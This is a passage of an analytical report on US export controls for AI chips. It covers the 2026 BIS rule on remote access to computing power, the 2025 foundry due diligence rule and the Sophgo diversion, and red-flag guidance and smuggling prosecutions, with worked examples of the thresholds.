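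The rule's license requirement applies to the chips, as the restriction on certain computers did in 2009. The rule is therefore narrower than the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) suggests when it describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

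Section 744.24 therefore seems not to cover chips in the United States, since nobody exports, reexports or transfers them abroad. A data center in Virginia could apparently keep renting thousands of H100s to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote access itself.

### Counting to 12 million

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPPs of the chips involved. For H100s, that works out at

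12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so a provider can rent 757 of them to Chinese companies without a license under § 744.24, and the 758th takes it over the limit. With B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is 333 chips. The Jakarta data center, with about 2,300 chips of that generation, would be almost seven times over it.

This cluster is small by the standards of leading AI companies, but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. The same training would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 757 chips. A customer could therefore train a model of that class without crossing the threshold, though by late 2026 such a model would be far behind the best.

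BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Japanese company rents chips to a Shanghai customer at two sites:

Tokyo: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000

Osaka: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800

Together: 14,248,800

Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, so the company needs no license if it runs them as separate facilities. If its software sends each job to whichever site is less busy and keeps the customer's data at both, the sites are linked and their total is almost 19 percent over the threshold. A site that only stores backup copies for the other is a harder case, because it replicates data without sharing work. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to customers from D:5 countries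 and Macau from the rest.

TPP has a drawback as a measure of rented computing because it measures speed, not volume. A customer that uses 800 H100s for one afternoon has access to the same TPP as one that uses them for a year, although the second gets thousands of times as much computing. The introduction to the rule also leaves unclear whether a provider must add its customers together. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in others to supplying "companies". Two unrelated Chinese startups with 400 H100s each would be over the limit together but not separately, and a cautious provider would count them together.

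### Who has to know, and when

Whether a chip seller has broken § 744.24 depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. A distributor that supplies the Osaka site without knowing that the Tokyo site exists has not broken the rule, unless it avoided finding out. BIS nevertheless writes that data centers and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. A knowledge test doesn't strictly require this, but a seller that asks its customers nothing takes a risk.

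The operator of the data center is in a different position because it knows what its machines are doing. If it starts selling significant computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, the change of use is itself a transfer that needs a license. This applies even to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. In the Japanese example, the company might keep its sites separate for a year and then connect them to save money. It would probably then need a U.S. license, even without adding chips or customers.

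The operator may not know who its customers are. In 2009, BIS told providers that they did not have to ask about nationality. Providers now have to trace the ultimate parent of anyone who rents a large number of chips, and the words "direct or indirect" mean they also have to consider resellers. If a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s and sublets them, the operator needs to find out to whom.

### Ninety days for existing services

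Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A provider that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline, because the EAR allow the government up to 90 days to resolve an application, and that period can be paused while the government waits for information. As BIS describes it, the grace period does not cover a provider that signed a Chinese customer in October but planned to begin service in December, because it was not yet providing computing power before November 19.

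A provider that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual penalty for breaking a binding rule, which normally leads to a fine or prosecution. BIS may have chosen it because a provider that continues its existing service has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips, so there may be no transaction for a license requirement to cover. Threatening to cut off future chips lets BIS put pressure on the provider without having to prove a violation.

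### Licenses for five more countries

The rule's other main control, a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, applies regardless of who later rents the chips. American-owned buyers are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The exemption doesn't extend to § 744.24. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a license for the destination but still needs one if it rents too many of them to Chinese customers. The two requirements combine as follows:

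| Data center | What it rents out | License for the destination? | License for remote access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 800 H100s to a Malaysian bank | No, with reports | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 800 H100s to a Chinese company | No, with reports | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 800 H100s to a Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 800 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
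| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 800 H100s to a Chinese company | No | Yes |

A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a license to serve a local bank, while an American competitor operating there only needs its supplier to file reports. BIS says the requirement is meant to prevent diversion, and it can presumably supervise American parent companies more easily. But the requirement also favors American cloud companies in some of their fastest-growing markets.

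The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. An investor planning a data center in the Philippines faces no license requirement for that destination today, but cannot know whether one will apply when the chips arrive.

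### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS's introduction leaves open the possibility that those projects were unlawful, though a provider might have expected a new license requirement to imply that they were lawful.

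BIS writes there that sellers already need a license to ship advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. How much this requirement covers depends on the meaning of "for." On a narrow reading, a chip is for a Chinese company only if the company or its subsidiary receives it. A broad reading also includes a chip that a Malaysian provider orders because a Chinese company has agreed to rent it. The broad reading would make a large part of the rental business illegal from the start.

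The broad reading has some merit. A Chinese customer may choose the hardware, pay in advance and use the chips for most of their working life, so that the provider owns them in little more than name. It would be odd if the law stopped the customer from buying the chips but let it arrange for someone else to buy them.

The narrow reading seems stronger, though. BIS calls § 744.24 a new control and "a logical extension of existing controls", and there would be nothing to extend if the old controls already covered these rentals. Wiley's lawyers also read the earlier law as letting data centers provide remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a license. And in its guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) let data centers keep using their chips if they were "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". BIS did not mention that serving Chinese customers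 might be inconsistent with the EAR.

The answer affects later dealings in the chips as well as penalties for past conduct. If a supplier delivered the chips illegally, General Prohibition 10 restricts what anyone who knows this may do with them. A bank that accepted 5,000 H100s in Johor as collateral for a loan would want to know whether it could legally sell them.

### What reliance on an opinion is worth

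A provider accused of an illegal rental in 2025 would likely cite the 2009 opinion, in which BIS said that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. The opinion gives little protection to a distributor accused of illegally shipping chips to a provider. BIS had never said that distributors could ship chips to any provider they liked, and shipping a server is an export of goods whatever the buyer does with it.

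Even the provider might find that its facts differ too much from those BIS considered. BIS ended its letter by warning that any deviation from the facts described might lead to different obligations. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 described pools of shared machines on which customers stored data or ran set programs, and said that the provider could not see what they were running. A modern AI provider may build a cluster for one customer, give it exclusive use for three years and employ engineers to keep its training runs going. Such a provider knows who is using which machine.

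On the other hand, BIS would look unreasonable if it punished a provider for an ordinary rental. It published the opinion, reaffirmed its reasoning in 2014, and kept the opinion on its website after Chinese companies began renting advanced chips on a large scale. A judge could well decide that the provider had no fair warning. The opinion is therefore probably a valuable defense against penalties for past rentals.

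An advisory opinion is worth much less as the basis for an investment. A data center takes years to pay for itself, and BIS ended the policy with three days' public notice and a 90-day period for existing customers. Putting the policy in a regulation would hardly have helped, because BIS can change regulations just as quickly. Because the opinion had stood for so long, it may have seemed more secure than it was.

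### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it aims to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as useful in Beijing as one trained on chips in Shanghai. BIS says such a model could assist with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. The earlier system was also hard to defend because it refused chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary but let the subsidiary rent them nearby.

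One objection is that renting leaves the United States with more control than selling. A provider can cut off a customer that turns out to work for the army, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in Shanghai. This argument is stronger for customers who rent chips to run models day by day than for those who train models, but § 744.24 treats both kinds alike. Once a customer has trained a model and downloaded the weights, cutting off its access comes too late.

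The rule is also hard to reconcile with the government's licensing decisions. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China in the six months to May 2026, and then required a license for a Chinese company to use 758 H100s in Norway. Officials can reply that the approved sales came with conditions, and that case-by-case review lets BIS impose similar ones on rentals. That is reasonable if BIS grants the licenses, but as with the H200, a provider can't predict from the published criteria whether it will.

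Providers can also complain that the rule covers much harmless work. A Chinese carmaker that runs a translation service on 800 H100s needs a license, and so does a Chinese drug company looking for new molecules, because the only exemption is for recommender systems. The threshold is fixed at 12 million TPP, so it will affect more customers as chips get faster and fewer are needed to reach it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The deadline for most existing services falls less than a month after that.

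### Can BIS enforce it?

Rentals are far harder for BIS to trace than shipments. A shipment leaves an invoice and a customs record, but evidence of a rental is mostly in the provider's contracts and computer logs, often in a country where BIS has no power to demand them. A Chinese company can also conceal its identity by renting through an intermediary. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported on the day BIS released the rule that American officials were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access.

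A Chinese company could also legally avoid the threshold by renting 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unrelated providers, none of which would need a license under § 744.24. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running a finished model, because each site can answer its own users. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects Chinese companies to move their training to China and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would achieve part of what the government wants, but it would also increase demand in China for smuggled chips.

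BIS's best tool is probably the power to refuse a provider its next chips, which it used for existing services. A large cloud company that plans to buy every new generation from Nvidia has a strong reason not to risk that supply for one Chinese customer. The threat is much weaker against a small company that has already bought all the chips it needs and will sell them in three years.

Early reactions suggest that many providers do care. By December 5, just over two weeks after the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or canceled. The total does not separate delays from cancellations, so some of these providers may only be waiting for a license. Others may have dropped customers that the rule would have let them keep, either because they could not establish who owned those customers or because they did not want to go through case-by-case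 review without knowing how it would work in practice.

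## Checks by chip foundries: the January 2025 due diligence rule

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips can still design its own and have them made by a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry needs a license to supply a Chinese customer with an advanced AI chip, but until 2025 it relied mostly on the customer to tell it how powerful the chip would be. In January 2025, BIS issued a binding rule on the evidence a foundry must have before it ships.

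### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that Huawei's Ascend processors contained a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American restrictions. In an August letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

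The committee puts the order at roughly $500 million of wafers and "millions" of dies. Huawei uses two dies in each 910C, so two million dies would be enough for a million processors, well above the 600,000 it planned to make in 2026.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the American government. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometers or below to Chinese customers. As with the A100, BIS bound one company by letter first and issued a rule for the rest of the industry about two months later. BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

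Because civil liability is strict, TSMC could have to pay even if Sophgo deceived it. The maximum penalty is generally twice the value of the sale, or about $1 billion on $500 million of wafers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the American investigation could lead to a penalty of that size or more. In August 2026, the committee still described the penalty as potential.

### Why the earlier warning sign failed

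BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 by adding Red Flag 19 to its guidance. A foundry was to be suspicious of any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whatever the customer said about the product's performance. It then had to investigate and, if it couldn't resolve its doubts, ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

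In the introduction to the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the red flag had not worked because it gave foundries no help with chips that exceed the 3A090 thresholds but have fewer than 50 billion transistors. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. Its TPP is about 1,940 and its die measures about 295 square millimeters, so its performance density is 6.6, which makes it a controlled chip under the density test. An order for a similar chip would not have raised the red flag.

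A foundry also often doesn't know what happens to a die after it ships. The die may go to a separate company for packaging, which encloses one or more dies in a finished chip. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have the packager combine it with others. The foundry could study the design file, but contracts may forbid that, and BIS concedes that performance is hard to judge from the file.

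BIS therefore looked for facts that a customer can't easily misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can work with the packager to determine how many transistors the finished chip contains.

### A presumption and three ways to overcome it

The rule binds two kinds of companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* defines "front-end fabricators" as companies that create the circuits on a wafer, and "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" companies, or OSATs, as companies that package and test chips for others.

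When either kind of company exports a logic chip made at "16/14 nanometers" or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. The data center presumption keeps a customer from simply claiming the exclusion for weaker chips that aren't for data centers. Unless the company overcomes the presumption, it must treat the chip as it would an H100.

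It can do so in three ways:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- An approved packager packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit depends on the year and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Shipment completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
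|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

On a literal reading, the transistor limit falls from 35 billion back to 30 billion in January 2028, then rises to 40 billion a year later. This looks like an oversight, and BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. A designer now planning a chip with 33 billion transistors can't be sure whether it will be within the limit in 2028.

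BIS published the rule on January 16, 2025, and required compliance from January 31, which gave companies only 15 days to prepare. In February, it had to correct the license requirement it had added to 3A090. The rule also exempted any item that BIS had released, within the previous year, from a license requirement imposed by letter, but other companies could not know which items those were.

### Counting the transistors

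BIS estimates the transistor count of each die by multiplying its area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter. If a package contains several dies, the foundry or packager adds their counts.

Suppose that in March 2025 a startup in Singapore has designed a chip that processes images from car cameras. TSMC is to make it on a 7-nanometer process, which by published estimates fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. The die measures 300 square millimeters, so the count is

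300 × 90 million = 27 billion.

That is below 30 billion, but the startup's own count is not enough. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, TSMC must attest to the count. If TSMC sends the dies to ASE, a Taiwanese packager on BIS's approved list, ASE must attest to the count for the finished package. With either attestation, TSMC can ship without a license. If the startup has hired a cheaper packager that isn't on the list, nobody can give the attestation, and the same chip needs a license.

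If the startup puts two of these dies into one package, the transistor count is 54 billion, and no attestation will help, even if the chip is useless for training language models. If the startup applies for approval as a designer, its own statement of the chip's TPP and performance density becomes acceptable. Alternatively, TSMC can apply for a license.

The formula uses the number of transistors that could fit on the die, so leaving space empty or using larger transistors does not lower the count. A newer process also makes the test harder to pass. On a 5-nanometer process with about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, the same 300-square-millimeter die would count as 41 billion transistors, above even the 2029 limit.

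At the other end of the range, a 16-nanometer process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimeter. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimeters, so it would hold under 25 billion transistors. An ordinary single-die chip made on that process therefore can't reach the limit, but someone still has to attest that it doesn't.

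*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an early analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, mainly criticizes the rule's breadth. A chip far below the performance thresholds can still be held up because the exporter lacks a reliable attestation.

### Approved and authorized designers

BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, nearly all of them large, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and a few foreign companies such as MediaTek, Sony and Nokia. It also approved 24 packagers, none headquartered in China.

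A company that wants to join either list sends BIS a request "in the form of an advisory opinion", with details of its ownership, record-keeping and compliance. Unlike an ordinary advisory opinion, this one gives the company a legal status that its competitors may lack. Several agencies review the request together, considering the applicant's compliance record, ability to prevent diversion, business relationships and home country's export controls. BIS can later suspend or revoke the listing. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau can't apply. A refusal doesn't create a new license requirement, and the company can apply again.

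BIS created the category of authorized designers to avoid stopping everyone else's orders in the meantime. It covers designers headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, which contain most close American allies, as long as they have no Chinese base or parent. BIS says these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

An authorized designer must give the foundry information about itself, and the foundry sends this to BIS every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips it sold. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025. The foundry must also complete a form with questions about the designer, such as whether anyone in the transaction seems to be overpaying or whether a freight forwarder is the final destination. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few companies can make these chips, while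 many design them.

This arrangement was meant to last until April 13, 2026. After that, a designer would be authorized only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days. On April 7, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications, so it may have been behind on them.

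It is unclear when the 180 days start. In 2025, BIS wrote that authorized status would end 180 days after a designer submitted its application, but in April 2026 it wrote that applicants might be considered authorized for 180 days after the December deadline. If a designer applied on May 1, 2026, its 180 days would end on October 28 on the first reading, leaving it without authorized status on January 1, 2027. On the second reading, it would be covered until June 29, 2027. The 2026 rule changed only the date in the regulation, which favors the first reading, but it would be perverse to treat early applicants worse than those who waited until December.

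BIS estimated that the extension would add 75 requests, at about half an hour each, and 20 approved designers, at about 19 hours each. These estimates cover only paperwork. They exclude lawyers' fees and the cost of a delayed product, which could be far larger for a small designer with one chip.

### A test in place of suspicion

Under general "know your customer" advice, a foundry cannot be sure when it has asked enough questions. Red Flag 19 set a numerical threshold, but the foundry could still end its inquiry only by satisfying itself or going to BIS, and the customers most likely to cheat could also give the most convincing answers. Under the 2025 rule, the foundry needs a specified statement from a specified party, and it can check in advance whether it will get one.

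BIS could have achieved part of this through guidance, for example by lowering the figure in Red Flag 19 to 30 billion. But a foundry that found nothing suspicious could still have shipped without a license. Under the rule, a foundry without an attestation needs a license even if the customer seems honest. The rule also binds competing foundries equally, so one that demands an attestation is less likely to lose the order to one that doesn't.

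The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. Because Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer, it would have needed TSMC or an approved packager to attest to the contents of the finished package. A packager assembling a Huawei processor could hardly have made that attestation honestly.

The transistor count only roughly indicates performance. A designer can build an efficient AI chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors that still meets the density test. An attestation overcomes the presumption for such a chip but doesn't change its classification. A foundry that knew the chip was controlled would still need a license to send it to China, so it can't ignore what else it knows about the customer.

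### Did the duty lapse in May 2025?

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not mention the foundry rule, which it had published separately a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. A year after that announcement, Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who had criticized the gap for sales to Chinese subsidiaries, argued that foundries such as TSMC no longer had to apply the heightened scrutiny. Tolomia reports that TSMC had no comment.

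His argument depends on how BIS had divided the controls between two rules. The foundry rule makes a company presume that a chip is a controlled AI chip. Such a chip needed a license to go to Singapore only because of the worldwide requirement in § 742.6, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS wasn't enforcing that requirement, a foundry could accept the presumption, skip the attestation and still ship the chip to Singapore.

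BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, arguably strengthened this reading, because BIS excluded buyers with Chinese parent companies from its promise of non-enforcement but did not exclude sales by foundries.

The best evidence against McGuire's reading is the extension of April 2026. BIS described the foundry rule's presumptions as current law, citing § 742.6, and gave designers eight more months to apply for approval. It would have had little reason to do this if foundries could ignore the presumption. A defender of McGuire's reading could answer that BIS was only keeping the regulations tidy, and that it had left the whole AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations too.

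John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS in a letter to confirm that the rule was still in effect, either by issuing guidance or by adding a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries to § 744.23. He wrote that many companies already seemed to read the rule as binding, but he worried that others would read it as not binding, or use that reading as a defense if BIS brought a case.

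The committee's own account shows how easily the two rules could be confused. *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's web page announcing the letter, says that BIS had "rolled" the list of vetted customers into the AI Diffusion Rule. If that were so, the promise of non-enforcement would have covered the list too.

A foundry would have taken a large risk by relying on McGuire's reading. If it had shipped dies to a Singaporean designer that turned out to have a hidden Chinese parent, it would have been liable for the mistake that the attestations are meant to prevent, because on BIS's account the sale needed a license whatever the foundry knew. The real gap was for designers that had no Chinese parent but were willing to resell to China. A foundry that didn't know of a designer's plan to resell could have supplied it without an attestation, and BIS would have found it awkward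 to object.

### Fewer routes from November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access also amended the presumption in the foundry rule. In doing so, BIS confirmed that the presumption was in force from then on, but did not clarify what foundries had been required to do over the previous eighteen months.

The main change is that some designers can no longer rely on an attestation by the foundry or packager. Morrison Foerster explain that this depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper report, lists the affected places as country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the five countries, including Singapore, for which BIS added a license requirement at the same time.

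For a 27-billion-transistor chip that TSMC makes and ASE packages, the position has changed as follows:

| Designer | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Approved, so its own attestation is enough | No change |
| Small Taiwanese company | Authorized, if TSMC reports to BIS; ASE can also attest | No change, but it must apply for approval to stay authorized after December 31 |
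| Singaporean startup | ASE attests | The startup needs BIS's approval, or TSMC needs a license |
| Chinese company | ASE attests | TSMC needs a license |

According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia that split a chip design into parts below the transistor limit and had foundries in Korea or Taiwan make the parts. The old test could miss this scheme because even an honest packager can attest only to the package it handles.

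The change is hard on small designers, who were the main users of the attestations. In 2025, the startup in Singapore could choose an approved packager and go ahead. It now has to convince a committee of American officials that it is trustworthy. A long history of buying advanced chips was one factor in drawing up the original list, and a startup can't have that. The committee's decision is also much harder to predict than a transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung, and they may lose business from such designers even though their own status hasn't changed.

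For Chinese designers, the presumption has become close to a rule that every logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or below needs a license, which would include chips for televisions and cars as well as AI chips. These companies can't become approved or authorized designers, and no foundry or packager can now vouch for them. But a front company could try registering in a country that isn't on the list, where an attestation would still be enough.

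The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demanded that foreign foundries, too, conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers. A foundry will find it harder to judge whether its research into a customer's shareholders was robust than to check whether a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This demand has brought back some of the uncertainty that BIS removed in 2025.

### What foundries have done

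The public evidence suggests that foundries became much more careful, and that TSMC sometimes went beyond what the rule required. CSIS cites reports that TSMC had halted shipments of orders packaged in China, even at facilities run by approved packagers. BIS's explanation of the rule had required packaging outside China only when the foundry did the work itself. TSMC may have concluded that a lawful shipment to a packaging plant in China wasn't worth the risk. CSIS therefore advised approved packagers to consider moving this work out of the country.

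The House Select Committee on China also wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo. The committee said that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, including after the May 2025 announcement. But it gave no evidence for this claim, and in the same letter it asked BIS whether investigators had found any diversion by foundries that ignored the rule. The foundries' quarterly reports to BIS are not public.

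The effect of the rule is also hard to separate from that of the Sophgo case. TSMC began cutting off customers in October 2024, three months before the rule existed. It faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and had business with American customers such as Nvidia and Apple to protect, so it would probably have tightened its checks even if BIS had issued only guidance. The rule may have mattered more for smaller packagers, which had not been caught and had less to lose.

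## Red-flag guidance and diverted AI servers

A finished AI chip usually goes into a server, which may pass through a distributor, a reseller and a freight forwarder before it reaches its user. BIS has never given these companies a test like the transistor count it gave foundries. For orders that need no license, most of what it tells them about checking a buyer is advice. BIS published the main document, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on May 13, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

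### What BIS asks sellers to notice

The guidance adds eleven red flags to the older "Know Your Customer" list. Many concern the customer's identity. A seller should be wary of a buyer that gives only a home address for a large order, has almost no online presence, shares an address with a blacklisted company or won't say where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Others concern shipping, such as an unknown delivery address or a consignee, like a mail center, with no obvious use for a large number of AI chips. Two more concern data centers. One is a site that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and the other is a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

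The first two flags are much less useful. One applies to customers that never received advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and the other to customers that did but have bought significantly more since. Almost any cloud company that expanded during the AI boom raises one of them, and BIS does not say how much weight to give either flag.

BIS also recommends seven steps for checking new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside country group A:1, which consists mostly of American allies. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should also tell the customer that the goods are subject to US controls and get a signed certificate naming the end user and the end use. The data center should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the machines.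 BIS suggests verifying this through a visit or an independent auditor. The last step concerns large power supplies.

None of these steps is compulsory, and BIS says its suggested paperwork is not meant to replace checks that already work for a company. But BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind" and says a customer's refusal to provide requested assurances may itself be a red flag. The law firm Hughes Hubbard sees the documents BIS issued that day as groundwork for cases based on awareness of a "high probability" of a violation.

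The guidance covers some sales that licensing does not. Several flags apply to "domestic or foreign" customers, and a sale from a distributor in California to a company in Texas is not normally an export. The seller would be liable if it knew that the buyer planned to smuggle the chips abroad, but without a license application, BIS has no chance to review the sale first. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that BIS specifically mentioned cloud providers outside the United States, whereas its earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones.

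### The 10-megawatt check

Electricity is a useful thing to ask about because a large power supply is much harder to invent than a website. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run

10,000 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 699 servers,

or about 5,600 chips, before counting the power for cooling.

BIS treats both too little and too much electrical power at a data center as reasons for concern. If a site can't run the servers its customer has ordered, the servers may be going elsewhere. If a site can supply 10 megawatts or more to servers with advanced chips, BIS says it merits "additional scrutiny" because it could train large models for Chinese companies. An honest operator of a large data center can therefore resolve the first concern but raise the second by documenting its power capacity. BIS does not explain what the additional scrutiny should involve or whether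 the 10 megawatts include cooling.

The 10-megawatt threshold also looks high compared with the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. A provider exceeds that limit of 12 million TPP by renting 334 B200s to Chinese companies. Those chips fit into 42 servers and draw about 0.6 megawatts. A seller that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss much smaller sites that might need a license.

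### An order from Manila

In December 2026, a distributor in California receives an order for 250 B200 servers, containing 2,000 chips, from a cloud company in Manila. (The companies are fictional.) The order is worth more than $100 million. The Philippines is not on the list of destinations that need a license, so the distributor has to decide for itself whether something is wrong. It finds five possible problems:

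| Warning sign | Question | Evidence that could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022 | Who runs the company, and who is paying? | A business license, bank references and contracts with its own customers |
| An offshore holding company owns 60 percent of it | Where is the ultimate parent's headquarters? | A certified shareholder register that agrees with an independent source |
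| The delivery address is a freight forwarder's warehouse | Where will the servers run? | Written confirmation from the data center, and a visit |
| The data center has 2 megawatts available | How will it power the whole order? | A contract with the utility, and the equipment on site |
| The customer rents out computing power | Who will use it? | A signed statement naming the main users and their headquarters |

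The first problem is easily resolved because the customer was founded in 2024 and could not have bought anything in 2022. Its bank and two of its clients confirm that it is a real business. The freight forwarder is handling customs clearance, and the data center confirms that the customer has leased a hall there.

The power supply takes longer to check. The order needs 250 × 14.3 = 3,575 kilowatts, or about 3.6 megawatts, so the site can run at most 139 of the 250 servers. The customer says the utility will connect another 3 megawatts in March. The distributor asks for the contract, confirms it directly with the utility and sends an engineer, who sees the new transformers being installed. The distributor then agrees to ship 120 servers now and the rest once the connection is working, provided its other questions are answered.

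The customer's main client is a Chinese game company that wants to rent 500 of the chips. At about 36,000 TPP each, they total 18 million TPP, which is above the limit for remote access. The distributor now knows this, so it must get a license or have the customer reduce the rental to 333 chips. The customer chooses the smaller rental and puts it in writing.

The remaining question is who owns the holding company. If the register shows that it belongs to a family in Manila, the distributor can ship. If it belongs to an internet company in Hangzhou, the sale needs a license, which BIS would probably refuse. The hardest case is a customer that won't provide the register and says its investors value their privacy. The distributor then has no proof of a Chinese parent but still has an unresolved red flag. Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance in the EAR, a seller in this position should refrain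 from the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application.

If the distributor ships anyway, it could be liable even without knowledge. In May 2026, BIS took the position that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad needed a license whatever the seller knew. Following the advice to investigate ownership therefore helps sellers avoid breaking a binding rule, but even a careful investigation doesn't protect a seller that gets the answer wrong.

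All this might take a month, and a rival that asks fewer questions could win the order in a week. Foundries face less of this pressure under their due diligence rule.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Most public information about how smugglers operate comes from criminal cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. They used false shipping papers, and more than $50 million in payments came from China.

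The government had also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who were in custody at the time. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained chips through buyers who falsely claimed to be purchasing for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license, and that workers then relabeled the chips in American warehouses. They also allege that Yuan helped organize inspections of the goods and discussed giving the authorities false information about the customer. These claims come from charging documents and are not part of Hsu's guilty plea. The court was due to sentence Hsu in February 2026.

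Most of this happened before BIS published its red flags, so the case provides little evidence about whether they work. It does show why BIS was right to include domestic buyers, because a supplier that checked only its foreign customers would have ignored a sale within the United States.

### The $2.5 billion server case

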